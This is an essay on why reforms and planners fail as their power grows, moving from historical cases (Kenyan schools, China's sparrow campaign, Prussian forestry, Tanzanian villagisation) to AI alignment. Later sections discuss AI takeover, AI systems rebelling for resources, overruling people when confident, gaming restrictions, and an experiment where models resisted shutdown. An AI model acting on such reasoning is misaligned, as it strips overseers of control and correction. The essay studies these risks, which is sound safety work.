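*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could repeat this by randomly dividing 192 state schools into three equal groups. The first group got no extra teacher, the second got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, and the third got one through the government on identical terms. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far maths and English scores in the other two groups had risen above those of the first after about 17 months.

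| Method of comparison | World Vision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The large gap appears only after the adjustment, because the government's schools happened to have better scores before the trial began. Bold and colleagues looked for faults in the random assignment and found none, so they had good reason to adjust. But the result depends so heavily on this one statistical choice that it needs to be replicated.

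The government paid its teachers about three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and visited fewer of its schools. Politics probably mattered too. During the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government gave all 18,000 permanent jobs. The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but nearly 40% of those working for the government thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those working for the charity. Some may have expected a permanent job however well they taught.

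The government could get good results with the right design. Its best schools, which combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that supervised the teacher, gained 0.53 standard deviations. But only four schools had that combination, and the ministry left the training out of its national scheme.

The reform failed partly because other people could resist it, so it is not a case of power spoiling a good aim. A ministry strong enough to ignore the union might have matched the charity's results, but teachers would have lost a means of defending their pay.

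### The war on sparrows

In 1958 China set out to exterminate its sparrows to have more grain, a goal hardly anyone in a poor farming country would oppose. Farmers had complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their crops, and he listed the birds as one of four pests, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes.

Biologists objected that sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. Mao went ahead with the campaign against sparrows even though one of the biologists, Zhu Xi, warned him that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered a plague of pests and had to import new birds.

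A farmer who thinks sparrows are a nuisance can chase them off one field. If caterpillars then eat the crop, the farmer learns from the mistake, and the neighbours still have their sparrows. Mao had sparrows killed across almost all of China at once. Millions of people smashed nests and eggs, banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion, and killed about two billion in two years.

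Because nobody had counted the sparrows before the campaign, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, used modern sightings and data on climate and soil to estimate how well each county suited the birds. They compared harvests before and after the campaign in 421 rice-growing counties and 495 wheat-growing ones. A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts can't reach them, did not decline in the same way. This makes it more likely that insects caused the losses, rather than some other upheaval of those years.

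On these estimates, the loss of the sparrows accounts for about a fifth of the fall in grain output during the famine of 1959–61, and about 1.95 million deaths. Estimates of the famine's total death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. The 1.95 million figure is rough because it depends on the assumption that the damage rose in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows.

Most of those people might have lived if the state had taken less of their grain. Officials expected harvests to improve once the sparrows were gone, which is probably why the counties that suited sparrows best had to hand over more grain just as their crops failed. In 1960 Vice-Premier Tan Zhenlin was still saying that yields were growing steadily. The farmers knew this was false but could not refuse the quotas.

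In the spring of 1960, after scientists sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China also reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. The quotas, however, did not come down until 1961.

### Forests in rows and people in villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott collected similar disasters, beginning with forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials feared that wood was running out. They wanted a large and steady supply, a sensible aim when people needed wood for heating and building. Their foresters cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-age spruce or pine.

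The new forests succeeded for a long time, reversing the decline in the wood supply and making so much money that other countries copied them. But one crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, and the problems appeared only in the second crop. The first had grown in soil that the old forest had enriched over centuries, and the new forest did little to replenish it. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20–30%.

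Peasants had suffered much sooner. The old woods had given them grazing, food, medicines and materials, and the state could take these away because it controlled the land. It never kept people out entirely, so they went on grazing animals and stealing firewood. The foresters tried to correct the falling yields, which they regarded as a mistake, but the peasants' losses didn't count as one by their standards because the plan was about wood. Grazing was a neglected attribute, like community well-being on the site that maximised watch time.

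Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, wanted peasants to have schools, hospitals, clean water and eventually electricity, none of which the state could easily bring to farms scattered across the countryside. In the 1960s people in more than a dozen villages in the Ruvuma region chose to live and farm together. They ran their own affairs until the ruling party dissolved their association in 1969. Between 1973 and 1976 the government moved about five million people into new villages, whether or not they wanted to go.

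In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) reports that officials put many villages beside roads, on poor or unfamiliar soil. Farmers lived too far from their fields to watch for pests, and crowding spread cholera among people and disease among livestock. Nyerere had thought it might be necessary to make farmers grow particular crops until they saw the benefit. A stronger state would have done more damage. Peasants ran away, smuggled their produce and delayed complying, and the government could not stop them all.

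### What a disaster needs

Scott thinks that the worst of these schemes had four things in common, and that a full disaster needs all of them:

1. The state simplifies society or nature so that officials can count it and rearrange it.
2. Planners believe too confidently that science lets them design a better order from scratch. Scott calls this belief *high modernism*.
3. An authoritarian government is willing to force the plan through.
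4. The public is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or economic collapse.

The first is an ordinary part of government, and no state could run a vaccination programme or pay pensions without it. Scott doesn't consider even high modernism dangerous in itself, because it could encourage useful reforms in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. If that is right, people with much the same vision might build decent housing in one country and cause a famine in another, depending on how well others can resist them.

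*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that including an authoritarian state in the book's list of causes is like blaming a wildfire on dry weather, undergrowth, wind and a committed arsonist. This is a fair complaint about a book whose main target is technocratic planning, but it makes the history more relevant to the dangers of power. California's reform was uniform, expensive and designed from above, but parents could complain and teachers could resign, and a few years of hiring partly fixed the disappointing result.

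Not all dictators cause famines. A lazy dictator who only wants palaces may do less damage than an energetic one who has a plan for every farm.

### Reforms that people can undo

Popper preferred small, adjustable reforms because he was concerned with suffering and because he thought governments could learn more from them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, and later in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that a government which changes everything at once cannot tell which change had which effect. A sweeping reform also upsets so many people that the government has to ignore complaints to get anything done, including those that would have revealed its mistakes. He called the alternative *piecemeal social engineering*. It could be as big as a national health insurance scheme, as long as people could see how the scheme was working and repair it without rebuilding the whole society.

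The sparrow campaign fits this argument. If China had tried it in a few counties first, an increase in insects would probably have revealed the problem by the second harvest. After 1978, the Chinese leadership turned to gradual trials of new policies. Frank and colleagues attribute this partly to its experience with drastic ones.

Popper's method would have worked less well in the forests. Suppose a cautious state had converted only 1% of its woodland each year. It would have converted all of it in a century, which is about how long the second crop of trees took to begin failing. Small steps protect people only if the results of each step appear before too many more steps follow. This is harder to ensure with a very fast optimiser, because even a one-season delay may be too long.

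Some good aims also cannot be achieved in easily reversible steps. A country that frees its slaves, for example, should not leave them easy to enslave again.

### Large reforms that worked

Smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign was global and its result was meant to be permanent, so it is a counterexample to the claim that big plans always fail.

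The smallpox campaign learned as it went. It began with plans to vaccinate whole populations, but a team in Nigeria ran short of vaccine in late 1966 and instead vaccinated people around each outbreak. This stopped the disease so effectively that it became a central part of the campaign. Failures in a district were also soon obvious, because smallpox covers people in sores.

Consent only partly explains the success of smallpox eradication. In India and Bangladesh in the 1970s, vaccinators sometimes broke into houses and held people down. This wronged those people but did not lead to a wider disaster, partly because the virus lived only in humans and did nothing useful for anybody, so eradicating it took away very little that people valued. China's campaign against sparrows, by contrast, killed birds that ate locusts.

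Other large programmes have gone well. Bold and colleagues mention campaigns to treat children for parasitic worms, which governments expanded after a successful trial in Kenya.

Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can show how force makes a scheme worse but not how often it does. Suppose 20 out of 100 schemes imposed by force end in disaster, compared with 2 out of 100 negotiated schemes. A historian who collects the disasters will find 20 forced schemes and 2 negotiated ones. The historian would find the same numbers if 2% of 1,000 forced schemes and 2% of 100 negotiated ones had ended in disaster. We would need to count the successes as well to tell these possibilities apart.

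In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared India with China more broadly. India had no famine like China's after independence, and they gave much of the credit to its newspapers and opposition parties, which made mass starvation politically impossible to ignore. But China had done far more to provide basic health care and food in normal times. They calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate killed more people every eight years or so than China's famine had. India's press and opposition did much less to prevent these deaths than to prevent famine. China's provision of health care and food saved a great many lives because a powerful government happened to want the right thing.

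### Would a planner who knew more have done better?

The most serious objection to using this history is that the planners were ignorant. DeLong points out that, decades before Scott, the economist Friedrich Hayek had explained that no central office can collect the useful knowledge scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a particular field or machine. A superhuman planner might be able to. It could have modelled the insects, tested the soil and measured each harvest itself instead of relying on officials who exaggerated to please their superiors.

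Many of the deaths in these cases came from errors that defeated the planners' own purposes. We should not expect a much more capable optimiser to repeat those errors, which weakens the analogy with superhuman optimisation a good deal. Mao wanted grain, and he spared the sparrows once he believed they helped to protect it. A planner with the same aim and a better understanding of biology would never have started killing them.

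Knowledge corrects mistakes about means, but it doesn't make anyone care about the people who get hurt. A forester who understood soil perfectly would have grown better spruce, but the peasants would still have lost their grazing. Similarly, Scott says that officials in general leave things out partly because society is too complicated to describe, but also because their purposes don't require a fuller description.

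Stalin's collectivisation of Soviet farming is a harsher example. Scott accepts high estimates of the deaths it caused, around ten million. The collective farms grew food badly, but Scott argues that they worked from Stalin's point of view because they let the state take grain, hold down rural wages and control the countryside. Better information might have helped Stalin take the grain with less waste, but it would have given him no reason to leave more of it behind.

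More knowledge could even remove some of the protection people had. Tanzanian peasants could slip away because officials didn't know where everyone was or what they were growing. If a planner knew these things, peasants could get away only if it chose to let them go.

Nyerere is the hardest case to judge, because he cared about the people he moved and was wrong about what would help them. The scattered knowledge Hayek described includes how much different things matter to different people, and a superhuman planner with Nyerere's aims might learn that as well. It could work out which families would be better off in a village and leave the others where they were. But some families who would benefit would still refuse to move, and more information about soil, cholera or schools would not settle whether the planner may move them anyway.

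## Which kinds of value hold up as power grows

Suppose two planners share Nyerere's aims and know exactly what would help every family in Tanzania. One moves a family whenever the move would make its members better off. The other does the same unless the family refuses. If a family would benefit from moving but doesn't want to, it can stay only under the second planner.

The two planners' values are about the same thing but have different structures. Values can also differ in whether they have an upper limit and in whether they concern results or actions. For each kind, we can ask what changes when its holder can do almost anything.

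### A gamble for ten billion units

An agent has one unit of resources. It can keep the unit or try to seize ten billion, but a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. Let *u*(*x*) be the value it places on having *x* units, with *u*(0) = 0, and let *p* be its chance of success. An agent that goes by average value will make the attempt when:

*p* × *u*(10,000,000,000) > *u*(1)

| Value of *x* units | Chance of success above which the agent tries |
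|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 1 in 10 billion |
| *x* ÷ (*x* + 1,000,000,000) | about 1 in 900 million |
| ln(1 + *x*) | about 3% |
| *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.01) | about 99% |

The linear agent gambles at almost any odds because it values ten billion units ten billion times as much as one. The agent in the bottom row gets 99% of its maximum utility from a single unit, so it risks that unit only when success is nearly certain. A ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee this caution. The agent in the second row has one too, but it needs a billion units to get halfway there, so it gambles almost as readily as the linear agent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling but rises very slowly, and Mazeika and colleagues found utilities of roughly that shape in language models.

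Caution also requires having something to lose. If the agent in the bottom row has only a thousandth of a unit, it will gamble at any odds above 9%, and if it has nothing, it will gamble at any odds at all. An AI system that wants paperclips and expects its developers to retrain it as soon as they notice has almost nothing to lose.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, therefore proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources and then paying them for their work. The utility function it recommends for wealth *w* is 1 − e^(−α*w*), where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the system thinks people are 51% likely to pay what they promise. It will prefer to cooperate if:

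0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*w*)) > 0.50

This is true once *w* exceeds about $394, a wage of about 10 cents a day. A linear system with the same doubts would want 98% of the universe. An extremely cautious system would have a different problem, because it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394.

No wage will prevent a rebellion if the system thinks it is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. More power doesn't change the system's utility function, but it makes a rebellion more likely to succeed. A 99% threshold might restrain a system that has to worry about monitors and failed plans, but not one that can do almost anything. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that people can make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which might reveal their own misalignment and help align the stronger systems that follow.

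A bounded agent that keeps recounting its paperclips could also use up unlimited resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, and has no other use for the galaxy, would have no reason not to turn it into machines for checking the count. One reply is that the agent values this extra certainty very little. If it is already 99.9999% sure, more checking can add at most one in a million to the probability that it has its paperclips, so a slightly larger risk of losing them would deter it. That reply fails if seizing the galaxy carries no risk. A better solution is to give the agent another value, such as a mild preference for leaving things as they are, which would outweigh the gain from checking however powerful the agent became.

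Limiting how much good outcomes can count is dangerous if there is no limit on how much bad outcomes can count. Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining their kind of caution with the single aim of maximising human welfare. A system that combined them would care so much about avoiding a hellish future that it might drive humanity extinct to rule one out, much like Smart's ruler with the painless weapon.

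This caution would also need to persist at much larger stakes than developers can offer in training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, but nobody can run the same experiment with the whole universe at stake.

### How demanding are different values?

Someone who would be happy with many futures has less reason to fight for control than someone who would be happy with only one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call a value *easygoing* if it rates a wide range of futures nearly as highly as the best that people could realistically achieve, and *fussy* if it rates very few that highly.

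Linear values are fussy about which futures count as near-perfect. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so by a linear value, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, a near-perfect society would also have to use its resources for almost exactly the right thing. Someone with linear values would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed excellent civilisation limited to our solar system.

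Putting a ceiling on the value of the whole universe hardly changes this. The universe is so large that people can alter its total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. The ceiling makes a practical difference only if it applies to the value people add.

Even then, much depends on how a value combines good and bad. Suppose *n* star systems full of flourishing lives are worth *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so that a single one achieves half the maximum, and the same formula gives the negative value of star systems full of suffering. A civilisation fills 10²² star systems, and all but one of them flourish. If good and bad are scored separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −½, so one miserable star system halves the total value. Subtracting the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula gives almost 1 instead. But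 this method has an odd result. If millions of galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one happy star system raises the value of the future from zero to half the maximum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a narrow group of values is easygoing, and that those values are not very plausible. But they are asking which values to use when judging the future, and a company choosing values for a machine has a different purpose. It is foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, but people can still reasonably employ a machine with that preference.

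### One value or many

An agent with only one value will give up everything else for it once it has the means, as the planner did when it emptied the city to eliminate crime. But if an agent has many values, it has a reason to hold back, because pursuing one too far damages the others.

How well this works depends on how the values combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six things that matter. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. An agent that multiplies its values will not sacrifice one of them completely for a small gain in the rest. But it will also consider most other people's futures nearly worthless, because few futures do well on everything. Neither averaging nor multiplying protects anything that is missing from the list.

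A single value without a ceiling can also take over a mixture. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system with a great many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never satisfy, and that this makes the whole mixture impossible to satisfy. We can see how strong the effect is by giving the most cautious agent in the gamble a very weak linear preference as well:

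*u*(*x*) = *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.01) + *x* ÷ 1,000,000

With one unit, the linear part adds a millionth of a point, too little for anyone watching the agent to notice. With ten billion units, it adds 10,000 points, and the agent will now take a gamble with anything better than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, whereas before it needed 99%.

Designers who could write the formula could put a ceiling on how much the agent values the total. If the agent values a total of *T* points at *T* ÷ (*T* + 0.01), it again needs a chance of about 99%. But developers train modern AI systems rather than writing down the systems' values, so they can't simply insert a ceiling.

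Carlsmith gives another reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). An AI system may want more resources without wanting them enough to seize power, because it may object to the methods or fear the results of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would be so easy that even a small benefit would justify it. If it would be harder, a great deal depends on whether the system has strong motives against trying.

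### Rules about actions

Carlsmith accepts the fragility argument for systems that care about the long-term state of the world and optimise for it extremely hard. He also thinks that current training methods would probably give such systems slightly wrong goals, and that even perfect goals would not stop them from taking over. He concludes that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. The safety of these systems would rest mainly on motives about their own actions.

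An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves a lie, even if refusing to lie today means it will tell five lies tomorrow. The rule gives it no reason to want power over anyone else. An agent that instead tried to minimise the number of lies could use unlimited power to do so, for instance by preventing everyone from speaking.

Carlsmith thinks rules of this kind can tolerate more error than goals can. He imagines an AI system that learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty would have kept the system from seizing power, schmonesty may well do so too, because it only has to give the right answer in the dangerous situations that actually arise. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either being a liar.

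Carlsmith compares following a rule against lying to sorting pictures of cats. A program with a slightly odd idea of a cat can still sort new photographs well enough, but it might produce something bizarre if it searched for the most catlike image possible. Like the sorting program, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Carlsmith points out that although people have argued for the fragility of value, nobody has made a comparable case that slightly wrong rules would lead to a catastrophic seizure of power.

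This is a good reason to prefer rules, but rules need to be more accurate as the search gets wider. Suppose a rule against dishonest plans mistakenly lets through one in a thousand. A system that thinks of 20 dishonest plans has about a 2% chance of finding one that passes, while a system that thinks of a million will find about a thousand. If dishonesty increases profit, one of those thousand will probably be the most profitable plan the system has.

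Carlsmith has a partial answer. If a system pursues profit only because someone told it to, a distorted understanding of its instructions may make it pursue profit less effectively. The system would then become less useful in strange situations instead of more dangerous. He makes his case mainly for systems of intermediate ability, whose developers can still limit what they can do. He thinks relying on a superintelligence with strange motives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

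Designers also have to decide how much weight to give a rule. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for absolute rules, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. If an AI system concludes that mass murder would produce the best results, it could be right, but it is much more likely that something has gone badly wrong with the system. Carlsmith thinks absolute rules are probably a mistake, because a system that gave a rule infinite weight would be too cautious about breaking it to be useful. For example, a delivery robot with an absolute aversion to any risk of killing someone would never make a delivery, because every trip carries some risk.

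A rule with finite weight has the opposite problem if the system's goal is linear. If the system counts a lie as a loss of 1,000 units, it won't lie to gain 500 units, but it will lie to gain ten billion. A ceiling on the goal solves this, which makes a modest rule much safer. For the agent that values *x* units at *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.01), the rest of the universe is worth less than 0.01 points once it has one unit. If it counts a lie as a loss of 0.02 points, no further gain can outweigh that loss.

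### The nearest permitted route

Even a rule with enough weight covers only the actions it describes. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers penalise the plan a system ranks highest, it may choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. If a city forbids its planner to impose a curfew, the planner may charge residents a large fee for going out after dark. If the city forbids the fee, the planner may stop the night buses and turn off the street lights.

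A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a winning fleet for a wargame tournament, mostly out of slow, heavily armed ships. The organisers changed the rules to favour more mobile fleets, but Eurisko won again the next year, partly because its fleet sank its own damaged ships so they would not slow the others.

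The essay suggests training a system on many examples of restrictions so that it learns what they have in common. A system that understood why people object to curfews would not need a separate rule about buses. But the training might instead teach the system that the easiest way to avoid new restrictions is to manipulate the people who write them.

Another approach is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not, so that a plan nobody has thought of is forbidden by default. This is safer, but if a city's planner could only choose among familiar policies, the city would lose most of the benefit of using it. Carlsmith hopes people will be able to point systems at the general idea behind the rules, perhaps just by telling them to accept correction. He acknowledges that if a system has enough ways to take over, even giving it perfect human scruples might not prevent a takeover,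 because it could look for a way that violated none of them.

### Giving others a say

The planner that lets families refuse to move follows a rule about its own actions, but the families decide how the rule applies. The planner doesn't need a complete theory of what makes their lives go well. If it has left out something they care about, such as living near their ancestors' graves, they can refuse without explaining why.

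A powerful planner can get round a requirement for consent by changing what people say. It could find the argument that would persuade each family, or ask when they are too exhausted to refuse. It could also choose who has a vote, counting children, absent relatives or future generations only when that gives the answer it wants. A requirement that restrains a district official may therefore do very little to restrain an agent that can predict and influence every reply.

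The best answer is to protect the process of obtaining consent as well as the result. The planner would have to avoid deception and pressure, let people consult others it does not control, and accept a refusal even if it is sure they would agree after a longer conversation. This works better if people also have a real means of stopping the planner, because a planner that merely values consent still judges whether it has obtained it.

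Giving others a say also makes bargains possible. Suppose the linear agent and the most cautious agent in the gamble want ten billion units for different purposes. If they fight and each has a 50% chance of winning everything, each can expect about half of what it wants. If the cautious agent instead takes one unit and the linear agent takes the rest, the cautious agent gets 99% of its maximum and the linear agent gets almost all of its own. Two linear agents that want the same matter for different uses have no such bargain and can at best divide it.

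Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that people may still reach an excellent future even if very few futures are excellent. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People with different values might similarly get most of what they want through trade, provided nobody can take everything without the others' consent.

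### Accepting correction

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a corrigible system. The system should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

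These conditions are hard to combine with ordinary goals. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it keeps running, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button.

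Thorstad objects that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it finds in the street, but prefers to drop them once he tells it to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request could also be evidence that the system is about to do harm.

An agent that defers to people only because it might be wrong will defer less as it learns more. Suppose a plan will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. People always stop a bad plan, but they also stop 1% of good ones by mistake. If the agent is 60% sure the plan is good, going ahead without asking is worth 2 units on average and letting people decide is worth 5.94. If it is 99.9% sure, going ahead is worth 9.98 and letting people decide is worth 9.89. Unless a very capable agent valued compliance for its own sake, it would overrule people whenever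 it was confident enough, and it would sometimes be wrong.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different solution, which is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. *Towards shutdownable agents* explains that, under some further conditions, the agent will never sacrifice anything to make one shutdown time more likely than another, so it has no reason to use resources to resist shutdown.

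Thorstad argues that this makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that gives it time to collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. Thornley's agent chooses between the short and long runs at random, so it averages 50.5 coins if each is equally likely. People also sometimes want a system to keep itself running, for instance by recharging its battery halfway through a rescue. And as Wiener warned, an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it.

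Deference in current models can depend heavily on wording. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad takes this as a reason to make requests clear, and he notes that nothing in the experiment could have caused serious harm.

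If a system does stay deferential as it becomes very powerful, whoever gives it orders gains that power, so the system is only about as safe as the person it obeys. The usual reply is that this problem is familiar, since people have centuries of experience restraining rulers and none restraining superhuman machines. But much of that experience relied on rulers needing other people, whom an obedient system could replace. A deferential system therefore still needs several overseers and must refuse some orders.

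### Doing what people would want

An indirect goal specifies how a system should find out what to aim for. The best-known example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A system with this goal would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

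Greater ability could improve a goal like this, because a better forecaster should make fewer mistakes about what people would want. A system with this goal would also not be stuck with the moral views of the 2020s, as a system with a fixed list of human values might be.

But before the system can make its forecast, someone has to decide whose wishes count, which changes to a person are improvements, and how much agreement is enough. A more intelligent system can't correct these choices if they define what it is trying to find out. Carlsmith and Grace both doubt that people's values would converge after reflection. If values don't converge, a system that requires wide agreement might do almost nothing, while one that requires less would have to choose between the wishes of different groups.

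The system might also use people's hypothetical wishes to overrule their actual ones. If a family refuses to move, the system could reply that they would agree if they understood cholera as well as it does. That may be true, and the family may still have the right to stay. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that wiser people would probably want to keep the right to refuse, in which case the system would respect it. This is reasonable, but the family has to trust the system's forecast of what wiser people would want.

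Yudkowsky discussed letting one person examine the outcome and veto it before the system acted. That would catch an obvious disaster, but not a mistake that took fifty years to appear. Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's term *sovereign* for a system that people trust to optimise the future and that accepts no correction. He thinks a sovereign's goal would have to be far more accurate than a corrigible system's motives. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about building corrigible systems, and would like them to help people decide later whether to build a sovereign.

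The table sets out how each kind of value tends to fail in very powerful hands, and what protection remains.

| Kind of value | Typical failure | Remaining defence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Risks everything for a tiny chance of more | Other agents strong enough to stop it |
| Bounded | Seizes power once success is almost certain, or spends everything on making sure | Something to lose, and a separate reason to leave other things alone |
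| Single | Sacrifices whatever it leaves out | Limits on its holder's options |
| Plural | One value without a ceiling takes over | A ceiling on the total |
| Rules about actions | The agent finds a harmful plan that the rules permit | Bounded goals, and a short list of permitted actions |
| Giving others a say | The agent manipulates people into agreeing | Protection from pressure, and a real power to refuse |
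| Corrigible deference | The agent serves whoever gives the orders | Several people in charge, and orders it will refuse |
| Extrapolated volition | A mistake in the method becomes permanent | Correction by living people |

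## How to test whether a value holds up

A rule against lying, a requirement for consent or a ceiling on utility may work well until its holder is powerful enough to get around it. To find that point in advance, testers have to change one thing at a time. If an agent becomes more capable, gains new options and escapes its overseers all at once, any of those changes could be the reason it turns harmful. Each of these five tests changes something different.

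| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined unlimited power | The power people imagine the agent having | The wording of the goal | The goal ranks highest an outcome that the people affected could not live with |
| Cross-judging | Whose best outcome the judges see | The judges' values, and the resources each side may use | People who agree on ordinary questions find each other's best outcomes nearly worthless |
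| Rising pressure | How hard the agent searches | Its goal, options and overseers | An independent score falls while the agent's own score rises |
| Wider option set | What the agent can do | Its goal, search method and overseers | It picks a new option that leaves people worse off than its old choice did |
| More authority | How many people can veto its plans | Its goal, ability and options | It proposes worse plans when fewer people can refuse them |

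### Unlimited power on paper

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test needs only a written goal and some imagination. Testers list outcomes without asking whether anyone could bring them about, rank them by the goal, and show the top few to people who would have to live with them. "Reduce reported crime" fails once someone lists an empty city, which ranks at the top because nobody is left to commit or report a crime. A subtler goal may pass only because nobody thought of the outcome that would have ruled it out.

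Testers can use a method ecologists have for counting fish to estimate how many bad outcomes they have missed. Two teams search separately for bad outcomes that the goal ranks highly. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's outcomes, so it has probably found about a quarter of the total, which suggests there are 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious outcomes and miss the strange ones, which a superhuman optimiser might well find.

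This test doesn't work on values that a model learned in training and nobody wrote down. A goal that fails the test may still be safe when a mayor pursues it.

### Judging one another's best outcomes

Value fragility is partly a claim about how people would rate each other's ideal worlds, so researchers could test it by asking people for those ratings. Groups with different values would each describe the best world they could build with a given amount of resources. Judges from every group would then score each description on a scale where 0 is a world with nobody in it and 100 is the judge's own ideal. They would also score the present world, to show whether they prefer it to another group's ideal.

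The testers would separately measure how often the groups agree on everyday questions, such as when to break a promise. They could then have each group score the others' ideal village, country and galaxy. Suppose two groups agree on 95% of everyday questions, and score each other's ideal village at 90, country at 70 and galaxy at 10. That would be good evidence that small differences in values matter more as power grows. If they scored the galaxy at 85 instead, Katja Grace's doubts about fragility would look well founded.

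Judges may mark a world down because it is unfamiliar or badly described. To check for this, each judge should also score a utopia written by another member of their own group. A harder problem is that people's descriptions run to a few pages and leave out most of the details, which a reader will fill in sensibly but an optimiser might not. The judges also score worlds by their current values, while much of the dispute is about the values they would hold after reflection.

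### Raising the pressure

OpenAI produced its over-optimisation curves for language models by increasing the optimisation pressure and measuring the results against a large reward model, which served as the independent standard. For a goal that matters to real people, the standard would have to come from people who did not help design the agent's score and who rate the results without seeing it. The testers could decide in advance how large a fall in these ratings would end the trial, then double the search effort at each step.

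Detecting a small fall in the average rating takes many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, testers need about 1,600 at each level to have an 80% chance of noticing that the average has dropped by 0.1. Averages can also hide rare disasters. If 3,000 trials produce no disaster, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, which would still allow nearly 1,000 disasters if the agent makes a million decisions.

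The human judges' ratings are a proxy for the value being tested, and a capable enough system might learn what pleases the judges. The testers also don't know whether the score would have fallen sharply if they had doubled the optimisation pressure again.

### More options and fewer vetoes

To test whether a value holds up when an agent has more options, testers give the agent a short list of actions, record its choice, then add new actions and let it choose again. Some of the new actions should be improvements, because otherwise an agent that ignored everything new would pass, though it would be useless for finding better policies. The main weakness is that testers can add only options they have thought of, and the worry is that powerful optimisers will find others. A detailed simulation helps, because the agent can combine ordinary actions in ways its designers did not foresee.

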